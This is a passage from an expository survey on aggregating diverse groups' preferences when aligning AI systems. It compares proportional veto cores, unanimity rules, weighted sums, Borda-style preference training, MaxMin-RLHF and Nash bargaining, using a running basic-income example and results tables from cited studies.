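Chooi and colleagues say the distribution of statements should be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model without preference training, or asking a model to write from the perspective of randomly chosen voters. The second method can remove a minority's protection altogether. If every member of Large and Middle contributes a version of A and every member of Small contributes a version of C, A makes up 85 per cent of the statements. Any minority in this position would need more than half the votes to block the majority's favourite. Real people's statements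 vary more than this, and some are compromises, so the loss of protection would usually be smaller.

### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six topics, including abortion, healthcare and policing. GPT-5 mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all the statements from each voter's perspective. The researchers gave the rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then calculated the smallest tolerance at which each chosen statement would be in the core of the full set. A lower number means the statement survives objections with less tolerance.

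The table gives the average results for two topics. Plurality picks the statement that the most voters rank first, and the veto rule is Ianovski and Kondratev's simultaneous veto. The language model was given the 20 voters' backgrounds and wrote a new statement for them.

| Method | Abortion | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous veto | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0033 |
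| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128 |
| Language model | 0.0030 | 0.0105 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 |

The veto rule did best on all six topics. It did very well with only 20 voters and 20 statements, far fewer than the worst-case formula requires. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. Schulze came much closer to the core than plurality, although it offers minorities no guarantee. The standard voting rules ranked in the same order on real election data. Among them, the Borda count came closest to the core, so a developer could use it as a simpler substitute for the veto rule.

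Statements written by the language model beat Schulze's choices only on abortion. They tied on policing and did worse on the other four topics, even though Schulze was limited to existing statements and the model was not. On abortion, the model did much worse when all the voters were conservative. When given only the topic, it scored 0.28 (lower is better), worse than a random statement at 0.18. Adding the voters' backgrounds lowered its score to 0.11, while the veto rule scored 0.001. A developer who lets a model write compromises therefore still has reason to check them against the preferences of the people concerned.

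The test favours the veto rule, because the researchers scored every method by the property the rule is designed to achieve. The same model also wrote and judged the statements, so real voters might be less predictable. The Schulze method matters here mainly because the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator tested with real groups, uses it to choose among drafts.

### Adding acceptance to the core

The core uses rankings, which don't show whether anyone finds an option acceptable. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example of this problem. Three voters choose among options a, b, c and d. The first accepts b and c, the second accepts b and d, and the third accepts c and d. Suppose each voter ranks the two acceptable options highest and puts option a in third place. The voters then rank d, c and b last, respectively. Each voter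 can block one option, so the core contains only a, which nobody accepts.

Their alternative gives more protection to people who accept more options. If a group contains more than half the voters and every member accepts at least half the options, at least one member will accept the winner. If every member accepts at least 80 per cent, the same guarantee holds for any group with more than 20 per cent of the voters. A unanimity rule creates the opposite incentive, because a group that accepts fewer outputs can block more of them. However, the guarantee requires only one member to accept the winner, so it gives the rest of the group weak protection.

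Dong and colleagues keep the rankings and add each voter's acceptance threshold. In their disapproval veto core, a coalition blocks an answer if it meets Moulin's condition and none of its members accepts the answer. Like a unanimity rule, this produces a set of permitted answers. In the running example, with one vote per group, it permits B, C and R, the same answers as the unanimity rule. With votes by population, it permits all four, because Small has too few voters to block A by itself and voters cannot help block an answer they accept.

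The disapproval veto core protects minorities, but it can permit an answer that most people reject if they don't agree on enough better alternatives. Doubling everyone's veto power would solve this, but it would also double the power of every small group. Dong and colleagues prefer a version in which a coalition's power depends on how many people accept the option. In their approval-weighted veto core, a coalition S blocks an option if none of its members accepts it, and everyone in S prefers to it a share of the menu larger than

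1 − (number of people in S) / (number of people who accept the option).

Options that nobody accepts are always blocked. If everyone outside a group accepts the options it wants to block, a group of 10 per cent can block about 11 per cent of all options, and a group of 30 per cent can block about 43 per cent. Half the voters can block everything they reject. To block A, Small would need more than 20 per cent of the votes instead of 25, since 20/80 is exactly a quarter.

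### How often do minorities need the protection?

Dong and colleagues compared these rules on their 319 CoVal cases. They checked whether each rule failed by permitting a response that a minority could block under the disapproval veto core, or one that fewer than half the participants accepted.

| Rule | A minority could block a permitted response | Most people rejected a permitted response |
|---|---|---|
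| Majority approval | 50 of 319 | 0 |
| Disapproval veto core | 0 | 52 of 319 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definitions of the rules, so they don't show that the rules work well in practice. In about one case in six, majority approval let through a response that a sizeable minority strongly objected to. Simply giving minorities proportional vetoes let through unpopular responses about as often.

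With four responses, a minority can block one that a majority accepts only if it makes up more than a quarter of the participants and all its members reject that response and prefer the other three. At CoVal's average of about 17 people per prompt, that takes at least five people, or four under the approval-weighted version. A group the size of Small would usually have had two or three people on such a panel, too few to block anything under either rule. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether these rules protect the smallest groups.

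The problem was more common in the kidney donation survey. In 37 of its 60 cases, majority approval permitted a recipient whom a minority could block. This never happened in the Moral Machine cases. The difference fits the earlier finding that countries' averaged preferences are much more alike than individuals' are.

Dong and colleagues also combine the approval-weighted core with a second filter that compares options in pairs. If at least one option is acceptable to everyone, the combined rule permits exactly the options that everyone accepts. Otherwise, it still lets minorities block some options and never permits one that most people reject. A developer could use it to keep the unanimity rule when some option satisfies it, and otherwise scale each group's veto power to its size. The system would still need a fallback, because the approval-weighted core's vetoes are stronger than Moulin's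 limit and so the core can be empty.

### A core for whole policies

A group could also apply a proportional veto to everything a system does, rather than to one answer at a time. Alamdari and colleagues represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a geometric shape, and the volume of a region replaces the number of options. A coalition with 30 per cent of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer the policies in a region with slightly more than 70 per cent of the total volume to that policy.

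Suppose a system can answer the basic-income question only with A or C, and its policy is the share of replies that give A. Small prefers less A, and the other two groups prefer more. With votes by population, Small can block any policy that gives A in more than 85 per cent of replies, and Large and Middle together can block any that gives it in less. The core is therefore 85 per cent A and 15 per cent C, within a small tolerance. With one vote per group, the core is two thirds A and one third C.

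This version gives Small some of the answers it prefers, which a veto over single answers does not. But Small's average score is 1.75 with votes by population and 2.67 with one vote per group, both below the 4 it gets from a refusal. Proportional influence over a policy is a poor way to handle an answer that does serious harm each time the system gives it, though it may be a fair way to divide attention between topics or viewpoints.

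Alamdari and colleagues prove that the core always contains at least one policy and that an algorithm can find one efficiently. However, their experiments favour quantile fairness, which requires a policy to rank high enough among all possible policies for every person. A policy in the core can still rank very low for a person who belongs to no large coalition.

### Choosing between majority and minority power

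Developers can also use rules that fall between majority rule and Moulin's core. In *k-ApprovalVeto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) study a family of rules with one setting, k. Each voter gives one point to each of their k favourite options and then casts k vetoes. Each veto removes a point from the voter's least favourite remaining option, or eliminates that option if it has no points left. If k equals the number of options, the possible winners are exactly Moulin's core.

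A larger k protects smaller minorities but can make the result worse for people overall. Kizilkaya and Kempe measure how much worse with a model in which voters and options are points in space, and a voter's dissatisfaction is their distance from the winner. The rule uses only rankings, so it can't always find the option with the smallest total distance. The last column of this table shows how many times larger than the minimum the total could be in the worst case with four options.

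| k | Smallest group sure to block its least favourite option | Worst-case total dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 times the minimum |
| 2 | more than 50% | 5 times |
| 3 | more than 33% | 7 times |
| 4 | more than 25% | 7 times |

No rule that uses only rankings, without randomness, can have a worst-case bound below 3. Moving from k = 3 to k = 4 gives smaller groups more protection without raising the worst-case bound. Typical values could be much lower than these bounds.

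If one instead measures only the dissatisfaction of the least satisfied voter, every value of k has the same worst-case guarantee, at most 3 times the minimum. This is surprising because a larger k is supposed to help minorities. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave the discrepancy as an open question. One possible reason is that blocking a group's least favourite option doesn't ensure that the winner is close to that group.

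*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) uses a more general version in which voters and options can have different weights. A developer could use voter weights to give Small 26 per cent of the votes, just enough to block A on a menu of four. The mathematics can't determine whether a group of 15 per cent should have that much. Rossi also fixes a flaw at k = 1, where the rule can declare a tie between two options even though everyone prefers one of them. Adding a tiny amount to every option's weight removes the worse option. With 100 voters and four options, any amount below 1/296 does this without raising the worst-case cost.

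In other recent work, Aziz and colleagues consider outputs with several items, such as a list of principles or a statement with many points. They let a group demand that a certain number of items from a set it dislikes stay out. For example, if five items compete for two places and a majority prefers two of them to two others, at least one of those others must stay out. They prove that a selection meeting all such demands always exists. But checking whether a given selection meets them is computationally hard in general, which could make a long list difficult for outsiders to audit.

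When stakeholders decide only the order of a fixed list, such as principles ranked by priority, a veto can only limit how high an item ranks. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, found that a group may be able to keep any one disliked principle from ranking too high and still find several of them near the top together. Their stronger rule limits how many items from a disliked set can appear among the first few. They prove that a ranking satisfies this rule exactly when the reversed ranking gives groups proportional representation under reversed preferences. Developers can therefore adapt existing methods for electing representative committees to protect groups from items they dislike.

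## How does a veto compare with weighted sums?

A weighted sum multiplies each group's score for an answer by a fixed weight and adds the results, and the answer with the highest total wins. No group can block an answer by itself, but every group's score affects the total, and strong feelings affect it more than weak ones. With population weights, the winner is A, the flat endorsement of a basic income, which is the only answer the unanimity rule excludes. A averages 7.90, against 7.65 for B, the more hesitant endorsement, and 6.00 for C, the balanced summary.

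The choice depends on the weights. Replacing B with A gives Large and Middle one extra point each and takes four from Small. If Small's weight is w, the weighted average changes by (1 − w) − 4w, so B beats A when w exceeds 20 per cent, however the rest is split between Large and Middle. With three equal weights, B wins. If Large and Middle keep their relative weights, Small would need about 68 per cent of the total for its favourite, C, to win.

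### Why no weights act as a veto

A developer might try to protect Small with a very large weight. Suppose Small gets 90 per cent of the weight, Large 7 per cent and Middle 3 per cent. C now has the highest total, but A wins again if Large's score for A rises from 10 to 70. The same can happen with any positive weights, because Small's loss lowers the total by a fixed amount, and a large enough gain for another group makes up for it.

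Even if all scores are limited to between 0 and 10, fixed weights can't protect every group. With three groups, at least one has no more than a third of the weight. An answer that scores 0 with that group and 10 with the other two has a weighted average of about 6.7 or more, so it beats a refusal that every group scores 4. Vetoes can protect every group, since giving one to Middle doesn't weaken Small's. Constrained training gets around the problem by adjusting the weights until each group's average score reaches its minimum.

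Weighted sums are easy to use, which helps to explain their popularity. Xiong and Singh describe a shortcut for developers who have already trained a separate model for each group. The developers raise each model's probability for an answer to the power of its group's weight, multiply the results together, and rescale. This gives the ideal model for the weighted sum with no further training. Under this formula, however, a small group's objection counts for little. If training on Small's preferences alone makes A a million times less likely, a weight of 15 per cent reduces that to a factor of about eight in the combined model.

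Weighted sums can also miss a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two parties of equal size and three options. One party values the options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other values them at 0, ½ and 1. With equal weights all three options tie, and with any other weights one party's favorite wins, so no weights single out the middle option. A unanimity rule with a threshold of 0.4 for each party would permit only that option.

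### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Utilitarian philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held that the overall good is the sum of individuals' well-being, but as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, they offered little reason for adding. An economist, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied one. His theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it has three premises:

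1. Each individual ranks prospects by expected utility, the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
2. The overall ranking, which says which prospects are better for society, also follows expected utility.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is called ex ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows the outcome.

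If all three hold, there are weights that make the overall ranking a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with two people, Ann and Bob, who like different fruit. Imagine a coin toss in which either both get a fruit they like or neither does, and another in which exactly one of them does. Each person has an even chance in both tosses, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good overall. If V is the overall value of an outcome and V(neither) is zero, the second premise gives

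½ V(both) = ½ V(Ann only) + ½ V(Bob only),

so V(both) is the sum of the other two values. When only Ann's outcome varies, the overall ranking has to follow hers, so V(Ann only) is her utility multiplied by a constant. That constant is her weight.

Critics have challenged every premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Real people often break the rules of expected utility, for example by giving certainty extra importance. The theorem also gives no reason to add the Bradley–Terry scores used in reward models, because those scores measure how consistently people choose one answer over another, while Harsanyi's utilities measure which risks people would accept.

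In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility to society. Suppose a single treat can go to Ann or to Bob, and the two outcomes are equally good. Expected utility implies that tossing a coin for the treat is no better than giving it to Ann, although only the toss gives Bob a chance of getting it.

People who value equality can reject ex ante Pareto at the step where the proof relies on it. They prefer the coin toss in which both win or both lose, because neither ends up behind the other. Greaves also cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that individuals have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. All three groups might prefer an answer only because they share a false belief about its effects.

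Even if we accept the premises, the sum may not be a sum of well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that utilities derived from choices under risk might not match how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that economists first welcomed Harsanyi's theorems as pathbreaking, and that Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. Greaves defends Harsanyi, arguing that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory, so he was entitled to supply one.

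The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, which is a bigger gap for an AI developer. Equal weights for all individuals require a further premise of impartiality, which *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes as indifference to swapping individuals. Applying that premise also requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's. In the running example, the result depends on whether Small's weight is above or below 20 per cent, and Harsanyi's three premises allow either.

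The theorem does show a drawback of strict vetoes. Suppose an AI agent can take an action that has a 95 per cent chance of ending like B and a 5 per cent chance of ending like A. Its expected score is 9.05 for Large, 6.05 for Middle and 4.8 for Small, and refusing gives each group 4. Every group expects to do better with the action, but a veto over anything that might end like A forbids it, while a veto over expected scores would allow it. A group that still refuses must think that no chance of A is small enough to accept, in which case a score of 1 understates how bad A is for that group.

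### Preference training as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference training ranks responses by their Borda scores. It doesn't calculate a weighted sum, because annotators only say which of two responses they prefer. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity underlying the Borda result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

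A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. The best fit then satisfies

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. In other words, the model's predicted win rate for each response equals its actual win rate. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

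This table applies the formula to the basic-income question, with each pair of answers equally common in the data and ties counted as half a win.

| Answer | Wins against A | Against B | Against C | Against R | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| B | 15% | – | 72.5% | 100% | 62.5% |
| C | 15% | 27.5% | – | 100% | 47.5% |
| R | 15% | 0% | 0% | – | 5% |

A wins easily. For B to win, Small would have to make up about 36 per cent of the population, whereas in a weighted sum it would need only 20 per cent of the weight. Comparisons record that Small prefers B, but not that it loses four times as much from A as each of the others gains.

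The Borda count can still favour an answer that most people find tolerable over the majority's favourite. In the earlier society of 100 people, a majority vote picked option a, which forty people ranked last. Option b has a higher Borda score than a, 70 per cent against 60, because nobody ranks b last. An answer that many people rank last loses many comparisons, so polarising answers tend to do badly. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the Borda count rewards blandness.

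However, a tendency to favour tolerable answers doesn't guarantee a minority any protection. With two candidates, the Borda count is a majority vote, so 49 per cent of the population can lose every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money. A weighted sum could avoid this by counting the size of that harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

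Adding responses can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the developer adds five paraphrases of B, each slightly worse than B in everyone's view. B beats them every time, while A beats them only 85 per cent of the time, so B's Borda score rises to 86 per cent and overtakes A's. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, though the developer must still decide what counts as a duplicate. They also point out that many developers keep only the majority's verdict on each comparison. Training then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins all three of its contests, and would whether Small made up 15 per cent of the population or 49.

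Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far such methods can fall short of the highest possible average. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the trained model achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number b measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

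(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)).

At b = 5 the worst-case distortion is about 2.5, so the model may achieve only 40 per cent of the best average. Standard preference training can do worse. Its worst-case distortion is at least about b for large b, and can grow exponentially with b if the model has to stay close to the reference model.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the reference model writes. If the two match and the developer caps the rewards, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Collecting comparisons on the reference model's own responses should therefore help raise the average. It wouldn't help Small, because A has the highest average.

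Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. Despite its name, it is not a form of Nash bargaining. In the example, it would also give A every time.

### The worst-off-group rule

The worst-off-group rule picks the answer whose lowest group score is highest, which in the running example is C.

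The rule resembles a principle that the philosopher John Rawls defended against Harsanyi. Both imagined someone choosing for a society without knowing which member they would be. In the running example, Harsanyi's chooser would treat the scores as a gamble and take A, which has the highest average despite a 15 per cent chance of getting only 1. Rawls's chooser would compare the worst position under each option and take C.

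Unlike the unanimity rule, the worst-off-group rule always returns an answer. If all groups have the same threshold and at least one answer is acceptable to everyone, the rule returns such an answer. If no answer is acceptable to everyone, it returns the one that comes closest to the threshold for the worst-off group, so it could also replace a fixed fallback.

The worst-off-group rule, however, needs more information than either a veto or a weighted sum. Adding 6 to all of Small's Bradley–Terry scores changes no predicted choice, but it raises A's lowest score to 7 and switches the worst-off-group rule's choice from C to A. A weighted sum would still rank the answers as before, because every total rises by the same amount. A weighted sum needs a point to mean the same for every group, and the worst-off-group rule also needs every group's scores to start from the same level.

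Comparison data may not contain the information that a rule protecting the worst-off needs. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care which answer it gets looks the same as one split evenly between two strong preferences. The rule has to tell these populations apart. Two comparisons per person are enough under certain assumptions about how people choose, provided that the developer records which comparisons came from the same person.

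The worst-off-group rule can also let one hard-to-please group decide the outcome. Suppose a fourth group, with 1 per cent of the population, scores the refusal 3 and every other answer 2. The rule now picks the refusal, because its lowest score is higher than that of any other answer, although the other three groups all prefer B and C. A veto threshold can prevent this. If the fourth group's threshold is 2, it vetoes nothing, and the developer can still choose B. Under the worst-off-group rule, a group keeps its influence for as long as its score is the lowest, so groups also have a reason to understate their scores.

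### MaxMin-RLHF and later methods

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to the training of language models. The method first finds the groups by assigning each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, refitting each model to its own annotators, and repeating both steps until the assignments settle. Then, in each round of training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Like constrained training, this protects a group's average reward but not its reward on each answer.

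In the experiments, a single reward model trained on equal amounts of data from two groups predicted the second group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing, and accuracy for the first rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for three pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. Each cell gives the first group's figure, then the second's.

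| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than a single reward model trained on data from unequal groups. A single reward model trained on equal groups is probably a fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF also seems to have been trained on equal groups. Compared with that model, MaxMin-RLHF did 8 points better for the second group in one pair and 2 to 3 points better in the others.

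The first group lost almost nothing. Even the best single-reward model for that group, across all the group sizes tested, beat MaxMin-RLHF by only about one point, which means little with 50 test prompts. The loss may also have been small because the groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. GPT-4 simulated the annotators in the main experiment, so the results don't show how the method would work for real groups that object to each other's preferred answers.

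When preferences conflict, protecting the worst-off lowers the average. *Which Preferences to Train On* (2026) includes a lemma that gives the size of this drop. Suppose a model trained for the average scores Δ lower than a cautious model in hard cases, which are a share ε of all cases, and Δ higher in the rest. Choosing the cautious model then lowers the average score by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is 0.7Δ when ε is 15 per cent and 0.98Δ when ε is 1 per cent. The paper's cases are different weightings of a model's objectives, but the arithmetic is the same for groups of people. Protecting a smaller group lowers the average more, because fewer people benefit.

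In the basic-income example, moving from A to C lowers the population-weighted average by 1.9 points. The step from A to B lowers it by only 0.25 and raises Small's score from 1 to 5. The step from B to C lowers it by another 1.65 and raises Small's score by just one more point. A unanimity rule that picks the permitted answer with the highest average selects B, so here it gives Small most of the protection C would, with about an eighth of the reduction in the average.

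Training for the worst-off group is also harder. *MPO* (2025) lists three drawbacks of MaxMin-RLHF, which are unstable training, the need for several reward models and compute-intensive reinforcement learning. Xiong and Singh's projection method, described earlier, reduces the computation needed.

*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a way to postpone the choice of rule. The developer prepares a small portfolio of models so that, under each of many rules, at least one model comes close to the best result. People then choose among the models. In the running example, a portfolio of three models that give A, B and C would cover every power mean from the weighted average to the worst-off-group rule. Somebody still has to pick one of the three, but they can compare the models' answers instead of arguing about which exponent to use in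 the power mean.

A system that knows which groups its users belong to can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm for this that works even if groups overlap. It learns from one comparison per user and aims to ensure that, within each group, no fixed mix of answers would win many more comparisons than the system's own answers. The number of comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so it needs about 15 times as many when that group is 1 per cent of users as when it is 15 per cent.

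In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback. This means the group got about 93 per cent of the average rating its best fixed mix would have given it, up from 78 per cent. Every group did better, which is possible with coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. The method wouldn't help Small if it objects to other people receiving A, or if the system has to give everyone the same answer.

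The table compares the three rules when the system gives everyone the same answer.

| Rule | Result in the example | What it needs to know | Always returns an answer? | What it guarantees the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | permits B, C and R | whether each group accepts each answer | no, it may need a fallback | no answer below its threshold, unless the fallback is |
| Weighted sum | A | weights, and scores in comparable units | yes | nothing |
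| Worst-off-group rule | C | scores with comparable units and levels | yes | at least the highest minimum score that any answer offers, which may still be unacceptable |

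## How does a veto compare with Nash bargaining?

Nash bargaining gives each group a veto. If any group refuses to agree, they all get the disagreement point, which here is the value of the fallback. Each group can therefore exclude any outcome that leaves it worse off than the fallback would. Nash bargaining also includes a rule for choosing among the remaining outcomes, whereas the unanimity rule leaves that choice to the developer.

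The mathematician John Nash set out the problem for two parties in 1950, in *The Bargaining Problem*. Its ingredients are the outcomes the parties could agree on and the disagreement point. If u_g is the value of an outcome to group g, and d_g is the value of disagreement to that group, the solution maximises the product of the gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (u_k − d_k),

among outcomes in which every gain is positive. In the running example, a refusal gives every group 4.

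| Answer | Large's gain | Middle's gain | Small's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flat endorsement | 6 | 3 | −3 | excluded, because Small loses |
| B: hesitant endorsement | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| C: balanced summary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

B wins. The formula applies only when every gain is positive, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Without this condition, an answer that gave Large 6 points and took 3 from each of the others would score 54.

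The veto can replace one of Nash's original assumptions, that the parties never settle for an outcome if another would be better for both. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the solution stays the same if one instead assumes that each party does better than the status quo.

If the system may randomise, it can achieve a slightly higher product of gains than B. Giving B in two thirds of replies and C in the rest produces average gains of 4, 2 and 1.33, and a product of about 10.7. Small gains more than under B alone, at Large's expense.

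Bargaining over a whole policy also lets groups trade between topics. Large vetoed answer D, the advice on fasting while taking insulin, although Small badly wanted it. Compared with a refusal, D is worth −1 to Large, 1 to Middle and 5 to Small. If the two questions are equally common and the groups bargain over both, answering with B and D gives Large, Middle and Small total gains of 4, 3 and 6. The product is 72, compared with 10 for B and a refusal, so Small gets its medical advice. However, A and D together also leave every group better off than two refusals, so Small's veto no longer excludes A. Any veto over a whole policy has this drawback.

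### Why multiply?

Nash derived the product from four axioms:

1. Pareto optimality: no other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's position, all parties gain equally.
3. Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility changes nothing.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the solution.

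The running example shows how the proof works. Because of scale invariance, we can measure each group's gains in units of what it gets from the best mixture, which is 4 points for Large, 2 for Middle and 1.33 for Small.

| Answer | Large | Middle | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture is worth 1 to each group, and no answer or combination of answers totals more than 3. If the groups could choose any division of gains totaling at most 3, Pareto optimality would require the full 3 and symmetry would require an equal split, so each group would get 1. The real problem allows only some of those outcomes, but (1, 1, 1) is one of them, so by the fourth axiom it is the solution to the real problem too.

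Nash bargaining's scale invariance is a practical advantage over both weighted sums and the worst-off-group rule. If Small's reward model doubles all its scores, including the score for the refusal, the products for B and C double too and B still wins. A constant added to all of Small's scores cancels out. But Nash bargaining needs more information than the yes or no used in a unanimity rule, because it depends on how much better each group considers one outcome than another. Nash's utilities, like Harsanyi's, describe which risks a party would accept, and Bradley–Terry scores don't measure that.

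Because Nash bargaining uses risk preferences, it can also give a party less for being cautious. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two parties who divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. One values a share at its size, and the other, who is averse to risk, values it at its square root. Nash's solution gives the first party two thirds of the pie, because the cautious party would rather accept a modest share than risk getting nothing. This is plausible as a prediction, since patient negotiators who take turns making offers reach a division close to Nash's solution. It is much less attractive as a principle of fairness, which is how a developer uses it when dividing influence among groups.

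### Rival solutions

The axiom that critics usually reject is the fourth. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from a different set of four axioms. It gives each of two parties the same fraction of its best possible gain:

(value of the outcome − value of disagreement) / (party's best possible value − value of disagreement).

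With more than two parties, exact equality may be impossible or wasteful, so the rule maximises the smallest fraction. It satisfies a monotonicity condition in place of Nash's fourth axiom. Roughly, if new options improve what one party can get and leave the others' best possible values unchanged, that party shouldn't end up worse off.

Nash's solution can violate this condition. Suppose two groups both score the fallback 0, and the menu contains answers worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5). Nash's solution is (7.5, 7.5). A better model then writes an answer worth (10, 7). Both groups' best possible scores are still 10, and the second group can now get more than before for any given gain to the first. But Nash's solution is now the new answer, so the second group's score drops from 7.5 to 7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes (10, 7) with (0, 10) and gives both groups about 7.7. One could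 defend Nash's solution here because the first group gains 2.5 points and the second loses only half a point.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the opposite weakness, because an answer that nobody will receive can change the result. In the running example, the best possible gains are 6 for Large, 3 for Middle and 2 for Small. The solution happens to match Nash's mixture, and it gives every group two thirds of its best possible gain. If the developer removes A from the menu, Large's best possible gain falls to 5, and B's share of replies falls from 67 to 55 per cent. Large therefore benefits from having A on the menu even though Small will always veto it.

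The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain over the disagreement point. The worst-off-group rule maximises the lowest score instead, but the two rules give the same result when the fallback gives every group a score of 4.

| Rule | B's share of replies | C's share | Gains for Large, Middle and Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 100% | 0% | 5, 2, 1 |
| Nash | 67% | 33% | 4, 2, 1.33 |
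| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67% | 33% | 4, 2, 1.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, without A on the menu | 55% | 45% | 3.64, 2, 1.45 |
| Egalitarian | 0% | 100% | 2, 2, 2 |

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to groups that have to share one predictive model. The disagreement point is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and each group's best possible value comes from the model that suits it best. In one example, the model predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain from a good model. A method that minimises the largest shortfall from each group's best model gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement, but left white workers worse off than the baseline by 74 per cent of what they could have gained.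 The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave each group 57 per cent of its possible improvement.

That comparison shows what a disagreement point adds. All three bargaining solutions give white workers a veto over a model that harms them, but minimising the largest shortfall does not, because it doesn't use the baseline.

People may find equal fractions fairer than Nash's product. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that Nash's solution tends to react more strongly to one party's bargaining advantage. It also cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which participants preferred something closer to the equal-fractions (Kalai–Smorodinsky) solution.

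### Who sets the disagreement point?

When two companies negotiate, the disagreement point depends on what each would do without a deal. For an AI system, the developer decides what happens if the groups don't agree, and so influences the result before bargaining starts.

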